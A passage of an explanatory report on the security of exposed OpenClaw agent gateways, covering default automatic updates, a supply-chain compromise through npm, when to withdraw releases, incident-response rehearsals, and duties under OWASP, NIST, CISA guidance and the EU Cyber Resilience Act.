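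SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the number of exposed OpenClaw systems rose after the first scan, whereas with most software it usually falls as people install patches. The number rose because new users were arriving faster than existing users were securing their gateways.

OpenClaw can update itself, but OpenClaw's *Updating* states that this is off by default. The gateway only writes a hint in its log at startup, which many owners will never read. With automatic updates on, the normal release channel waits six hours and then spreads installation over the next twelve, so nearly every running gateway would have a fix within a day. Several advisories appear each day, too many for an ordinary owner to decide on each one, so automatic updates should be on by default.

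The main argument against this is that an update can be harmful. In early 2026, an attacker took over the npm account behind Axios, a widely used package, and published a version containing malware. Zheng and colleagues report that this affected computers running OpenClaw. An owner can set npm to refuse any package younger than a chosen age, which gives others time to discover such an attack. OpenClaw turns this protection off during its own updates, on the grounds that an owner who asks for an update wants it now.

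Skipping the waiting period is sensible for OpenClaw's own package, but the installation also fetches the packages that OpenClaw depends on, so a newly poisoned one could get in. It would be better to exempt only OpenClaw's package. OpenClaw does check a new version in a temporary folder before replacing the old one, and owners can go back to an earlier version if something breaks.

### When to withdraw a version

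For most flaws, the project should release a new version and put a warning on the old one. Removing the old version breaks installations that depend on it and stops people from going back to it after a bad update. Removal makes sense when the published package contains malware, or when a flaw lets strangers take over the agent and no setting can prevent it. Removal stops new downloads but leaves every installed copy running, so the project must also tell existing owners to disconnect the gateway and replace its credentials.

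The operator of a hosted service can do better by taking it offline. Doing so during Moltbook's three hours of repairs would have protected the remaining tables while the team fixed them.

A small project can rehearse its response to a security flaw before a real one is reported. One person reports an invented flaw to the security address, another publishes a harmless new version, and both record how long it takes until a test installation is running that version. If only one maintainer can publish releases, the rehearsal should include a day when that person is away.

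### What laws and official guidance ask for

Most of the official texts are advisory. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) lists risks such as abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, compromised third-party components, and unexpected code execution. Zheng and colleagues cite an OWASP assessment that found exposed management ports and excessive privileges in newly installed agents. NIST, the US standards institute, addresses defaults in its *Secure Software Development Framework* (2022), which recommends that developers determine a secure value for every setting that affects security and ship the software with those values as defaults. The framework is voluntary and covers software in general.

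In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), CISA and its partner agencies say they would prefer products to start out safe and come with a loosening guide, which explains the risk of relaxing each setting. Many products instead come with a hardening guide, which explains how to make them safe. OpenClaw's strict example configuration is closer to a hardening guide. According to Zheng and colleagues, six authorities, including CISA, the US National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security centre, issued joint guidance in 2026 urging careful adoption of agents.

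CyberDesserts reports that on March 11, 2026, Chinese authorities barred state enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and told bank employees to declare existing installations. Private use continued. About half of the 63,070 gateways that Censys detected at the end of March were hosted on the cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires manufacturers of products with software to sell them in a secure default configuration, except when a product is made to order for a business. Automatic security updates must be on by default where they are suitable, and easy to turn off. Manufacturers must also provide a contact address for reporting flaws and repair them without delay, normally for at least five years. These duties apply from December 11, 2027.

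The reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must submit a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A foundation that supports such software for commercial use can count as a "steward", with lighter duties and no fines. OpenClaw's foundation may be a steward, depending on how it operates. A company that sells a product built on OpenClaw in the EU would normally be a manufacturer, and would be responsible for the product's default settings even if it kept OpenClaw's.
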